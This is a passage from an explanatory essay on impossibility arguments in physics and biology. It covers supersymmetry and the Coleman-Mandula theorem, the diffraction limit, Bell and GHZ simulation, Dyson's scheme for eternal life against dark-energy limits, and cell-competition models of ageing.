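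The assumption that turned out to matter was that symmetries can be represented with Lie algebras, which Coleman and Mandula used but which was not among the five. Lie algebras are the usual mathematics for changes that can be as small as one likes, such as turning an object. Tipping a book forward and then rolling it sideways leaves it in a different position from rolling it first. If A and B are two small changes, a Lie algebra specifies the difference between the two orders, AB − BA.

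Supersymmetry also needs a rule for the sum AB + BA, where A and B are two of its changes. These changes convert bosons into fermions and fermions into bosons. Bosons, such as the photon, have whole-number spin, and fermions, such as the electron, have a spin that is half an odd number. For certain pairs of changes, AB + BA is a shift in space and time, which ties supersymmetry to space and time as physicists had wanted. Lie algebras have no rules for such sums, so the 1967 proof does not cover supersymmetry.

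Physicists found this gap while pursuing other aims. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow published a supersymmetric extension of the spacetime symmetries in 1971. Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkiv, and then Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino, developed their own independently. Dardashti reports that none of their first papers mentions the theorem. Wess and Zumino first noted the apparent conflict in a footnote to a second paper. Mathematicians had described the wider structure, called a graded Lie algebra, in the mid-1950s, more than a decade before Coleman and Mandula's proof. *Flavour and Higgs physics near the Fermi scale* (2013) notes that the restriction to differences, unlike an assumption such as causality, seems to have no particular physical reason.

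The theorem still holds for the symmetries it covers, and it still rules out a relativistic version of the family of 56. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius extended it to graded Lie algebras, proving that supersymmetry is the only such algebra of symmetries that fits the other assumptions, as *From Symmetry to Supersymmetry to Supergravity* (2025) recounts. But a symmetry that the original theorem doesn't rule out may still not exist in nature. Experimenters have found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts, and the difference in mass between the proton and neutron turned out to have an ordinary explanation in the quarks they contain.

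### The diffraction limit

Builders of microscopes had an impossibility result of their own. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the finest detail that a light microscope can show. Imagine a specimen of evenly spaced stripes. Light passing through it spreads out at particular angles, and the closer the stripes, the wider the angle. If the light leaves at too wide an angle for the lens to catch it, the image contains no trace of the stripes. The smallest spacing that a lens can show is

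d = λ / (2n sin α)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, n measures how strongly the material between specimen and lens slows light down, and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens accepts. A very good lens used with oil has n sin α of about 1.4. With green light of 550 nanometres, d is 550/2.8, or about 196 nanometres. An influenza virus is about half that size.

Better lens-making could not help much, because sin α cannot exceed 1 and no suitable liquid has a very large n. Electron microscopes use a shorter wavelength, but they cannot be used on living cells. For more than a century, biologists took about 200 nanometres as the size of the smallest detail they could see in living things with light.

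In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way past it for specimens that carry fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and give off another. One laser beam excites the molecules in a spot about 200 nanometres wide. A second beam, shaped like a ring, forces those around the edge back to their dark state before they can glow, leaving only a small group in the middle. Neither beam breaks Abbe's limit, but the group that glows can be much smaller than either beam. Its width is roughly

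d = λ / (2n sin α √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the intensity of the ring and Iₛ is the intensity at which it switches off half of the molecules. With I a hundred times Iₛ, the 196 nanometres shrink to about 20. Microscopists have reached 20 to 50 nanometres in cells, and less than 10 with fluorescent defects in diamond.

In 2006 other groups, including one led by Eric Betzig, introduced a different method, which switches on a few scattered molecules at a time. Each molecule still appears as a blur some 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can locate the centre of a lone blur far more precisely. The error falls with the square root of the number of photons collected, so with 400 photons it is about 20 times smaller than with one, or roughly 4 nanometres under ideal conditions. Images made this way typically show details of about 20 nanometres. Hell, Betzig and William Moerner, who first detected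 single molecules by their absorption of light, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

All these methods drop the assumption that everything within one blurred spot shines at once. In Dardashti's scheme this is a physical assumption, about the specimen rather than light, and it does not appear in Abbe's formula. Still, Abbe wrote in 1878 that people might one day get past the limit by quite different means, with instruments that would share little more than the name with the microscope. The new methods help only people who can switch parts of their specimen on and off, so they are no use to an astronomer trying to separate two close stars.

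### A theorem for theorists and a machine for builders

The microscope builders found a physical assumption they could avoid. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) describes a case where nobody disputes the theorem, but it still doesn't stop a builder. The theorem, which Bell published in 1964, is about pairs of particles that physicists prepare together and measure far apart. If each result depends only on the local measurement and on information the particles carried from their common source, a certain combination of four averages cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments agree. Any theory of nature in which results depend only on those two things is therefore wrong.

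With three particles, theories of the same type require a certain product of three results always to be +1, while quantum mechanics predicts that it is always −1. A single run can in principle decide between them, so many physicists and philosophers regard this as the more powerful result. It is called GHZ, after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger.

An engineer, however, may want an ordinary machine that produces the same results. This is easy for the GHZ measurements. One part of the machine sends another a single yes-or-no signal about which measurement it made, and the other part reverses its answer when necessary. With n particles, n − 2 such signals are enough. For Bell's pairs, one signal reproduces the statistics of measurements in any direction. No signal has to travel faster than light, because the parts have time to communicate before anyone brings their answers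 together. The machine's designer can build these signals in, even though a physicist would reject a theory that relied on a conspiracy of such signals in nature.

Cuffaro imagines a man called Ray who claims that a sealed black box in an airport hangar is a quantum computer. A sceptic has to describe an ordinary machine that could give the same answers. If that machine needs only a few extra signals, Ray has not proved his claim. If it needs resources that grow exponentially with the size of the problem, Ray can reply that nobody could have built it. A machine whose parts double in number with each added particle would need more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe before it reached 300 particles. For arbitrary measurements on three or more particles in the GHZ state, the number of signals needed is probably unbounded. Those measurements give probabilities instead of certainties,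 so the limit on what can be built comes from the statistical results, not from the well-known all-or-nothing GHZ result.

A theorem that rules out an explanation of nature may not stop an engineer whose customer wants only a certain output, such as realistic data for testing laboratory software. The engineer can add a signal, a label or a helper that the theorist had good reason to leave out. Such additions do not help when the customer needs the thing the theorem excludes. A machine with a hidden battery can imitate perpetual motion for an afternoon, but it gives the buyer no free energy. Two banks cannot base a secret key on Bell's correlations if their devices fake them with numbers chosen in advance, because whoever made the devices would know the key.

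### What to ask of an impossibility argument

Anyone who meets a proof that nobody can live for ever, or a theorem about what AI cannot do, can put the same questions to it:

1. What goal does the argument exclude, and would something less demanding satisfy the people who want it?
2. What does the argument assume, including assumptions built into its mathematics that its author did not list?
3. What evidence supports each assumption, and does that evidence extend to the new case?
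4. If one assumption fails, how much of the goal comes within reach, and what would reaching it cost?
5. Does the argument cover every method, or only the methods its author had in mind?

Showing that an impossibility argument leaves out some methods does not show that any of them works. Hermann found the gap in von Neumann's proof, but she did not have a hidden-variable theory to offer.

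## Whether physics allows a life without end

A proof that nobody can live forever might start from probability or physics. The argument from probability is shorter, but it needs a premise from physics.

### The arithmetic of "for ever"

If the yearly risk of death stays constant, however small it is, the chance of surviving n years shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a yearly risk of one in 1,000, people live 1,000 years on average, but only about one in 22,000 reaches 10,000 years.

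Someone who faces a risk of death every year can still have a chance of living for ever, if the yearly risks shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Suppose the risk is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving one year is 3/4. For two years it is 3/4 × 8/9, or 2/3, and for n years it is (n + 2)/(2n + 2). As n grows, this chance falls towards 1/2, so half of the people who face these risks live for ever, although a third die within the first two years.

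Even if the risk of death falls every year, the chance of surviving forever can still be zero. With yearly risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows. This happens because the risks shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

Suppose a person tried to make their yearly risk of death fall fast enough by keeping copies of themselves in separate places. Each copy has a one in ten chance of being destroyed in any year, independently of the others, and the survivors replace the lost copies every December. The chance of losing all m copies in one year is then 1/10ᵐ. If the person starts with one copy and adds another each year, they have about an 89% chance of living for ever, provided that a restored copy counts as the same person. A slower schedule, with two more copies each time the person's age grows tenfold, would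 also leave some chance of living for ever. But on any such schedule, the number of copies and the matter needed to make them must grow without limit. With a finite stock of matter, the yearly risk can't fall below some floor unless each copy also becomes more durable without limit. If the risk has a floor, death is eventually certain, just as it is when the risk is constant.

### Dyson's scheme for thinking for ever

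Energy is as much of a problem as matter. The last ordinary stars will have cooled after about 10¹⁴ years, and anyone still alive will have to live on stored energy. The second law of thermodynamics also requires living things to pass waste heat to something colder. It seems obvious that a limited store of energy can sustain only a finite life.

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life need not end, because a creature can think more slowly and use less energy per thought as the universe cools. He assumed that the laws of physics stay the same, that physicists already know the relevant ones, that protons never decay and that the universe expands for ever. He also assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its particular molecules. He conceded that if consciousness does depend on flesh and blood, life ends when the last warm places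 run out of energy.

Dyson's main tool was what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. If a living creature were copied with every energy reduced by some factor, and the copy lived in surroundings colder by the same factor, then according to the hypothesis it would have exactly the same experiences, slowed down by that factor. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because the energies in a system set the pace at which it changes, but Dyson admitted that nobody could test it. The hypothesis applies to differently built snakes, each suited to its own temperature, and not to an ordinary snake on a cold morning, whose metabolism falls much faster than its temperature.

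Dyson assumed that a human being uses about 200 watts at 300 K and that each moment of consciousness lasts about a second, so a moment takes 200 joules. A copy built for 3 K would need 100 seconds for the same moment. Discarding a given amount of entropy releases less heat at a lower temperature, so the moment would take only 2 joules, and the copy would run on 0.02 watts. The speed of thought is proportional to temperature T, and power to T².

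Now let the creature lower its temperature over time as t^(−p). Its total thought and total energy use are then proportional to

∫ t^(−p) dt and ∫ t^(−2p) dt

The first integral grows without limit if p is at most 1, and the second stays finite if p is more than 1/2. When p meets both conditions, the creature can think for ever on a finite store of energy. Suppose p = 3/4 and the creature begins when the universe has age t₀. It never uses more energy than it would in a time 2t₀ at its starting rate, but its total thought still increases about tenfold every time the universe becomes 10,000 times older.

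Dyson then found that the creature would overheat. In nearly empty space it can lose heat only by radiating it, and he proved that the maximum power a body can radiate, for a given number of electrons, falls as T³ at low temperatures. At a tenth of the temperature, the creature produces a hundredth as much heat but can radiate at most a thousandth as much as before. For a society as complex as present humanity, using all the electrons in the Earth's biosphere, the lowest workable temperature is about 10⁻²¹ K. A society that can't cool any further uses energy at a steady rate and eventually runs out of it.

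Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, alternating between thought and sleep while its radiator keeps shedding heat. If the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to T, its average rate of thought is proportional to T² and its average power to T³. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, its total thought is then infinite and its total energy use finite. Taking p = 3/8, Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on 6 × 10³⁰ joules, about as much as the Sun radiates in a few hours.

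He found no comparable scheme for a universe that stops expanding and collapses. The background gets hotter in such a universe, and a creature would need infinite energy to speed up its thoughts enough to fit infinitely many into the time left.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call whatever causes this acceleration dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space grows. The next year, Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's scheme fails in a universe with a cosmological constant, and in any other expanding universe too.

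Krauss and Starkman began with how much energy a civilisation can collect. A cosmological constant carries distant galaxies away so fast that light they emit later never arrives. This puts a horizon around every observer, at about 18 billion light-years. Light from outside our local supercluster of galaxies stretches by a factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years, and after a little more than two trillion years its wavelength exceeds the width of the horizon. Without a cosmological constant, more energy may come into view, but they calculated that nobody could gather an infinite amount, because matter thins out as space expands and any collecting machine attracts matter from only a limited region. Vaas (2006) reports in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* that John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik disagreed. They argued that slight unevenness in the expansion creates temperature differences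 that could drive a computer for as long as one likes.

A minimum temperature refutes Dyson's argument, which already assumed a finite supply of energy. Physicists calculate that a cosmological horizon gives off very faint radiation, as the edge of a black hole does. With a cosmological constant, the horizon's temperature never changes, and Vaas puts it at about 10⁻²⁹ K. At the rate of stretching that Krauss and Starkman give, the radiation left over from the Big Bang will cool to that temperature in about 1.2 trillion years. After that, a creature can get colder only by running a refrigerator, which uses more energy than the lower temperature saves.

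Landauer's limit on the heat released by erasing a bit then gives a rough upper bound on how much more thinking is possible. A society that turned the whole mass of the Sun into energy and worked at 10⁻²⁹ K without any losses could erase about 2 × 10⁹⁹ bits. Dyson estimated that a society like ours uses 10³³ bits in each moment of consciousness, so it could have at most about 6 × 10⁵⁸ years of experience.

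Their other objections do not depend on a cosmological constant. Hibernation requires an alarm clock, and a clock, like a living thing, uses energy and has a minimum working temperature. Random thermal or quantum events will also eventually break any clock made from a finite number of particles, and nobody will be awake to mend it. Because the stock of matter is finite, the risk of failure cannot shrink to zero, so the earlier calculation about constant risk applies here too.

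Krauss and Starkman's most general argument comes from quantum mechanics. A finite object can have only certain energies, one of which is the lowest. A mind with a finite memory has to erase things to make room, which gives off heat and leaves the system at a lower energy. To have infinitely many thoughts this way, the mind would need infinitely many energy levels between its starting energy and the lowest, which a finite object does not have. A mind could avoid erasure by endlessly reshuffling the same data, but they declined to call that life.

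They suggested that strong gravity might let someone create a new universe, or send information into one, but considered this possible escape far more speculative than the rest of their paper. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues, in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, accepted that an eternal civilisation appears impossible and studied how one might leave messages for later civilisations. In a universe with a cosmological constant, new regions like our own occasionally form, and one of them might engulf a sturdy container carrying a message. Black holes form about e^(10¹²²) times more often than these regions, so the senders would need more than that many containers.

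### Two replies

Katherine Freese and William Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, accepted the argument about minimum temperature but pointed out that it depends on the kind of dark energy. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. Anything with w below −1/3 can speed up the expansion, and if w stays fixed between −1 and −1/3, dark energy slowly thins out. The horizon then keeps growing, and its temperature falls as 1/t. A hibernating creature's temperature only has to fall as t^(−p), with p between 1/3 and 1/2, so the surroundings always cool faster than the creature needs to.

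They also considered dark energy whose w changes, modeled as a field that slowly loses energy. In one family of these models, the field's energy varies as the nth power of its strength, with n negative. The horizon temperature falls fast enough if n is below −2. With n = −4, it falls as t^(−1/2), so the creature can use any p between 1/3 and 1/2. With n = −1, it falls only as t^(−1/5), and the creature runs out of energy.

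Freese and Kinney also proposed an answer to the quantum argument. The longest wave that fits inside the horizon sets the lowest available energy, so a growing horizon keeps adding lower energy levels. They called this speculative and were unsure whether such a system still counts as finite. But the gaps between a computer's energy levels depend on its own width, whatever the horizon does, so the creature itself would have to keep growing to use the new levels.

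In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson proposed a creature that does this. After two years of arguing with Krauss and Starkman by email, he conceded that they were right about digital life, which stores information in separate states with fixed gaps between them, but maintained that analogue life could still survive. His example was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the cloud's width to the power 3/2. If the cloud becomes four times as wide, each grain has eight times as many states and can store three more bits.

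This is a good answer to the quantum argument because it drops an assumption that Krauss and Starkman needed, that the thinking system has a fixed size. It does not work if there is a cosmological constant, because the horizon then stays where it is, so the cloud cannot expand for ever and the minimum temperature still applies. Nobody has shown how a cloud of dust could remember or think.

In 1979 Dyson wrote that immortality would hardly be worth having if one had to erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. A digital memory can hold only a limited amount per atom, so he suggested analogue records, such as the angle between two receding stars, which could be measured to a number of digits that grows with the logarithm of time. But while the expansion of the universe accelerates, matter for building new memory disappears beyond the horizon, and Freese and Kinney concluded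 that life might be immortal even though every individual is mortal. If a mind with a fixed number of possible states ran for ever, it would eventually only repeat earlier states.

### Laws and observations

The arguments against Dyson rest on several kinds of premises. The second law, Landauer's limit and the energy levels of finite objects are established physics, although nobody has tested them anywhere near 10⁻²⁹ K. The horizon's temperature follows from combining quantum theory with general relativity, and physicists generally accept the calculation, but no instrument could detect radiation that faint.

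Dyson's scheme depends on whether the universe has a cosmological constant and whether matter is stable, and both are matters of observation. Experimenters have watched large tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, which implies that protons last more than about 10³⁴ years on average, at least for one of the most likely kinds of decay. The scheme requires them to last forever. If they decay after 10⁴⁰ years, creatures made of atoms will be gone long before the energy runs out.

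Dyson, Krauss and Starkman all assumed that a mind is a finite system that processes information. This assumption is neither a law of physics nor a cosmological observation. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul would reject it, and the calculations above do not apply to souls.

### Is dark energy constant?

Of all these premises, the constancy of dark energy is the one that astronomers have recently begun to doubt. They fit their data with the formula

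w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. To measure the two numbers, astronomers compare distances with the amount by which the universe has expanded since the light set out. One set of distances comes from exploding stars of known brightness, called type Ia supernovae. Another comes from a preferred spacing between galaxies, which sound waves in the early universe left behind. Astronomers often add data from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

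Physicists usually give the strength of a result in sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a deviation of at least 3 sigma about once in 370 tries. Particle physicists usually require 5 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 1.7 million tries, before they announce a discovery.

In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, released an analysis of its first three years of data. Combined with cosmic microwave background measurements, the data favoured changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma, which *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats as the most robust of the team's figures. Adding supernova data gave 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three collections the team used.

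The highest figure, 4.2 sigma, fell to about 3.2 after astronomers recalibrated the supernova collection behind it and replaced an approximation for dust with an exact formula, according to *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026). New estimates of the masses of the supernovae's home galaxies moved the other two figures to 3.2 and 3.4. Camilleri and colleagues then merged two of the collections into one of 2,884 supernovae.

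Other groups used different data. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) analysed all six years of the Dark Energy Survey, including supernovae and the positions and shapes of galaxies. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) extracted more information from DESI's measurements of very distant hydrogen gas. In November, *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (Mukherjee and More, 2026) left out the microwave background and added the slight distortion that gravity causes in images of galaxies.

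| Analysis (2026) | Data | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott and colleagues, June | Dark Energy Survey alone | 2.2 sigma |
| Abbott and colleagues, June | the same with DESI and the microwave background | 3.0 sigma |
| Adame and colleagues, August | DESI and the microwave background | 2.7 sigma |
| Adame and colleagues, August | the same with supernovae | 3.2 sigma |
| Camilleri and colleagues, September | merged supernovae, galaxy spacing and the microwave background | 3.3 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the method |
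| Mukherjee and More, November | galaxy distortion, DESI, supernovae and data on the first atomic nuclei | 2.4 sigma |

The six results are not independent, because all but the first row use DESI's distances and several share supernovae. Still, when Abbott and colleagues left out each type of data in turn, the preference stayed between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma, so it does not come from one bad measurement alone. But Camilleri and colleagues found only a weak preference in a Bayesian comparison, which in effect penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses South Pole Telescope data, reports that two of the three supernova collections now give less than 3 sigma when combined with DESI and the microwave background.

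Cosmologists read this evidence very differently. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" by the DESI result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge said he was more confident that the team's interpretation was wrong than the team was that its result was not a fluke. A recalibration has already lowered one estimate of the result's significance by a full sigma, which is a good reason to wait. DESI has completed its planned survey, and the first dark energy results from all five years of data are expected in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*.

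Even a 5-sigma result would not settle the far future. Camilleri and colleagues' best fit has w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. If one extends the formula forward, w reaches about +0.9 by the time the universe is four times its present size, which nobody takes as a forecast. The formula is a straight line fitted to the past. An argument about living for ever needs to know what dark energy does over unlimited time, and a measurement of the last ten billion years or so is compatible with several endings:

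- Dark energy could go on thinning out without reaching a floor. The horizon would keep cooling, and Krauss and Starkman would lose their minimum temperature, as Freese and Kinney showed.
- It could fade for a while and settle at a smaller positive constant. The minimum temperature would be lower, and the total amount of thought would be larger but still finite.
- It could become negative, or leave gravity in charge of a universe dense enough to collapse. Dyson's calculation for a collapsing universe would then apply, with a finite amount of experience for everyone.
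- It could have w below −1 in the long run and grow stronger. Vaas describes the result, called the Big Rip, in which the expansion eventually tears apart even atomic nuclei.

A discovery that dark energy changes over time would remove one proof against eternal life, but it would not make eternal life possible. The alarm clocks needed to wake hibernating life would still break, finite memories would still fill up, and protons might still decay.

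### What physics rules out, and how soon

Eternal life is physically impossible if dark energy stays constant, the known laws hold, and minds are finite systems that process information. The first premise is now in some doubt. If dark energy instead thins out for ever, the case against eternal life is weaker and depends on whether every thinking system must have a fixed size and limited reliability. Dyson's cloud is a sketch of a thinking system that might not have a fixed size.

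These arguments concern only life that never ends. Krauss and Starkman themselves wrote that the available energy could support creatures with our metabolism for more than 10⁵⁰ years, and that their limits may matter more philosophically than practically. Vaas notes that random fluctuations could keep a civilisation going for any finite time, with a probability that falls sharply as the time grows but never reaches zero.

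None of these limits comes close to ruling out a life of a million years. A person using 200 watts would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ joules over that time, which sunlight delivers to the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second. The microwave background would cool by about two ten-thousandths of a degree. The yearly risk of death is a much bigger obstacle. For a 90% chance of reaching a million years, it would have to average about one in ten million. Even ten-year-olds in rich countries, who are among the safest people alive, have a risk of about one in ten thousand.

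## Whether ageing can be stopped

The yearly risk of death is low at age ten, but in adults it doubles about every eight years, so it rises roughly a thousandfold between the ages of 30 and 110. Biologists call this rise, together with declining fertility, ageing. Someone who stopped ageing would keep the risk of a young adult and could expect to live for centuries. The cosmological limits are irrelevant on that scale, so if physics forbids stopping ageing, the obstacle must be in the body.

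In 1957 the evolutionary biologist George Williams listed the "fountain of youth" with the perpetual motion machine among "scientific impossibilities" (quoted in Mitteldorf 2021, *Is aging inevitable?*). He argued from biology that natural selection works hardest against whichever part of the body fails first, so over many generations all the parts come to fail at about the same time. This is a good reason to doubt that a single remedy could stop ageing, but it does not rule out many remedies used together.

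### Myers's argument from entropy

In 2013 the biologist PZ Myers debated immortality with Yudkowsky, the science-fiction writer David Brin and the podcaster Eneasz Brodski. He posted his remarks on Freethought Blogs as *A short argument against immortality*. Myers supports research on ageing, but he called immortality "or even a close approximation to it" impossible. His argument has four steps:

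1. Entropy rises, and nothing escapes it.
2. A living body constantly replaces its parts, and any system of that kind loses information.
3. Every cell division can introduce errors. The body limits the harm by giving most cells short lives and replacing them from slowly dividing stem cells, but stem cells collect errors too.
4. Only reproduction resets the process. It produces many sperm and eggs, and selection removes those that don't work.

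He concluded that no individual can last indefinitely, and he found even 10,000 years "naive and unsupportable".

The first step does not support the conclusion because, as a reader, Bob Dowling, replied under the post, a body is not a closed system. The second law still applies to organisms, although some people say it doesn't. Every living cell produces entropy all the time, but the body can pass it on to its surroundings. An adult gives off about 100 watts of heat at around 300 K, which carries away about 0.33 joules per kelvin of entropy every second. In ten days that comes to about 290,000 joules per kelvin, more than the total entropy of 70 kilograms of water. The body can export far more disorder than ageing adds to it. In *The entropic view of aging*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) even propose, as a testable hypothesis, that treatments could work by lowering the body's entropy.

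Another reader objected to Myers's description of life as a "dynamic equilibrium". A body in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. Physiologists call the condition of a living body a steady state, and a constant supply of energy keeps it far from equilibrium. Thermodynamics sets no limit on how long a steady state can last if the supply continues.

The second law also doesn't explain why similar animals have such different lifespans, as the physicist Gregory Benford points out on Edge. Mice live three or four years at most, while naked mole-rats, which are also small rodents, live about thirty, according to *Epigenetic Mechanisms Impacting Aging*.

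The physicist Peter Hoffmann makes a better physical argument in *Physics Makes Aging Inevitable* (Nautilus, 2016). He accepts that bodies are open systems, but argues that the random motion of warm molecules constantly damages the machinery in cells, including the parts that make repairs. Because these parts depend on one another, one failure leads to more. Hoffmann concedes that people could in principle improve the repair systems, though he expects this to take a very long time, and he maintains that random damage will eventually overcome everyone.

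He is right about that, but even a constant yearly risk of death is eventually fatal, so his argument is about death, not ageing. The risk rises with age only if damage builds up, which depends on how fast the body removes it.

A model by the systems biologist Uri Alon, which Aging-US's *Physics Meets Aging* describes, makes this explicit. Leaving out random fluctuations, the amount of damage X changes with age t as

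dX/dt = ηt − βX/(κ + X)

The first term is the production of damage, which increases with age. The second is removal, which can never go faster than β and runs at half that speed when X equals κ. After age β/η, the body produces damage faster than it can remove it, and X grows without limit. Neither β nor η is a constant of nature, and if a treatment doubled β, that age would double. If production stayed constant below β, the damage would settle at a fixed amount and the body would not age.

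### Competition between cells

Myers's point about copying errors does not depend on the second law. Suppose each working cell has a one in 1,000 chance of being damaged in each time step, and nothing removes or repairs the damaged ones. After 1,000 steps, 37% of the cells still work, and after 5,000 steps, fewer than 1% do.

One remedy is to let healthy cells crowd out damaged ones, which they already do to some extent. *Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that disrupting this competition makes flies age early and strengthening it makes them live longer. But Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, argue that no amount of competition can stop a multicellular body from ageing.

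They give each cell two traits. Vigour, v, is how well the cell functions. Cooperation, c, is how much of its output goes to the rest of the body. A cell that loses vigour becomes sluggish, and one that loses cooperation may start a cancer. Let α be the share of cells whose replacement depends on competition, and f a cell's ability to compete. In a body of constant size, the average vigour and cooperation change in each time step by

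Δv̄ = α cov(v, f)/f̄ + Mv

Δc̄ = α cov(c, f)/f̄ + Mc

A bar marks an average over all cells. The covariance cov(v, f) is positive if vigorous cells tend to compete well. Mv and Mc are the average effects of new damage, and both are negative because a random change to a working cell usually makes it worse.

Without competition, the body fills with sluggish cells. Vigorous cells compete well, so competition can make up for lost vigour. But cooperative cells compete badly because they use resources to support the rest of the body. This makes cov(c, f) negative, so competition worsens the loss of cooperation and the body eventually fills with selfish cells.

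Nelson and Masel simulated cells that had a one in 1,000 chance per step of losing vigour and a one in 100,000 chance of losing cooperation. They chose the lower figure because about 1% of human genes affect the risk of cancer. When cells could lose only vigour, competition between them kept some cells working indefinitely. When cells could lose either trait, competition slowed the decline for a while, and then cancerous cells took over. Requiring two mutations for each loss instead of one delayed this outcome but did not prevent it.

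The result depends on three main assumptions:

- Damage never stops completely. A sufficiently good repair system might stop it, but Nelson and Masel point out that the repair system itself degrades.
- Growth does not rescue the body. An animal that keeps growing may face a falling risk of death for years, but they expect its cells to fail in the end.
- Most damage affects either vigour or cooperation. If selfish cells were usually feeble as well, competition would remove them.

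The third assumption can fail for a time. Immune cells in the thymus wear out faster than the bone marrow stem cells that replace them, so competition in the thymus can remove cells that have lost both traits. This works only with "a continuous influx of nondegraded cells", and the marrow stem cells gradually wear out too.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that selfish cells generally win. According to *Cancer as a disease of old age*, healthy neighbours often eliminate cells with cancer-promoting changes, in flies and in mammals. That should delay cancer, but one cell that gets past its neighbours is enough to start a tumour. *How and why does aging occur?*, a review from December 2025, still describes both routes of decline and holds that natural selection can slow the degradation of cells but cannot stop it.

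### Does the proof cover medicine?

Supporters of the result made large claims for it. The biologist Günter Wagner wrote that it has a "law-like certainty" and compared it with Gödel's theorems in mathematics (commentary reproduced in Bownds, *Forget about major life extension*, 2018). Masel said that stopping ageing "can't be done by natural selection or by anything else" (reported in Fight Aging!, *Theorizing that Aging is an Emergent Property of Cellular Competition*, 2017).

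Nelson and Masel themselves claim less. They write that the body's defences might slow ageing "perhaps even to negligible rates", and that their model shows only that decline is inevitable, not how large it must be. The theoretical biologist Josh Mitteldorf took up this point in *In the press this week* (2017). His counterexample is Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens in Utah that grew from a single seed. He gives its age as 80,000 years, though other estimates are as low as 16,000. Nelson and Masel could answer that plant cells hardly move, so a tumour in one trunk does not spread. But if their result is compatible with an organism that lives for 16,000 years, it does not support Myers's doubts about a lifespan of 10,000 years.

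Mitteldorf also argues that mathematical models can never prove anything impossible, since nature may not follow their assumptions. This goes too far, because a valid proof of impossibility holds wherever its assumptions do. He has better evidence that such proofs can depend heavily on their assumptions. In 1966 William Hamilton derived that natural selection inevitably produces ageing, but in 2004 James Vaupel, Annette Baudisch and colleagues used similar mathematics to show that selection can also favour organisms that do not age.

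He also objects that accumulated mutations have little to do with ageing as people experience it, which he blames on inflammation, insulin resistance and the shrinking of the thymus. Biologists have not settled this. *A novel theory of ageing independent of damage accumulation* (Wordsworth and Shanley, 2023) notes that some mutations that increase damage also lengthen life, and that old cells can regain youthful features while still heavily damaged. If accumulated mutations do contribute little to ageing, the cell-competition model may describe a process that would kill people only at ages far beyond today's lifespans.

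For anyone who hopes to treat ageing, the most important objection came from a reader of Mitteldorf's post, who noticed that Nelson and Masel do not consider restoring the balance from outside the organism. A doctor who removed damaged cells and added sound ones would add a positive term to each of their equations, and if the terms were large enough, neither average would fall. Nelson and Masel say that competition needs a continuous supply of undamaged cells to keep working. They show that a body cannot provide this supply for itself for ever, but they leave open whether a laboratory could.

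Masel replies to people who hope for a cure that things break no matter how hard anyone tries to stop them. Cells in a laboratory break too, but a technician can test them and throw away the bad ones without harming the patient. Cold storage also slows the damage enormously, and healthy babies have been born from embryos frozen some thirty years earlier.

The brain is a harder case because most of its neurons have to last a lifetime, and a new cell would lack the connections that store a person's memories. Doctors would have to repair neurons in place, which nobody knows how to do except in very limited ways. The cell-competition model does not include repair from outside, so it offers little guidance on whether they could.

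### Species that hardly age, and the germ line

*Horizons in the evolution of aging* calls ageing "apparently neither inevitable nor universal". *The Varieties of Aging in Nature* (Mitteldorf, 2017) discusses data that Baudisch collected on hundreds of animals and plants. She found that the steep rise in human death rates with age is one pattern among many. The risk of death stays flat in some species and falls for years in others.

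An animal whose risk of death stays flat for a few decades may still be declining too slowly for anyone to have noticed yet. Nelson and Masel cite field data showing that turtles, which once seemed not to age, do age. Naked mole-rats, once reputed never to get cancer, occasionally get it. These species are good evidence that animals don't have to age at the human rate, but weaker evidence that an animal can avoid ageing altogether, and they don't show how to change the way humans age.

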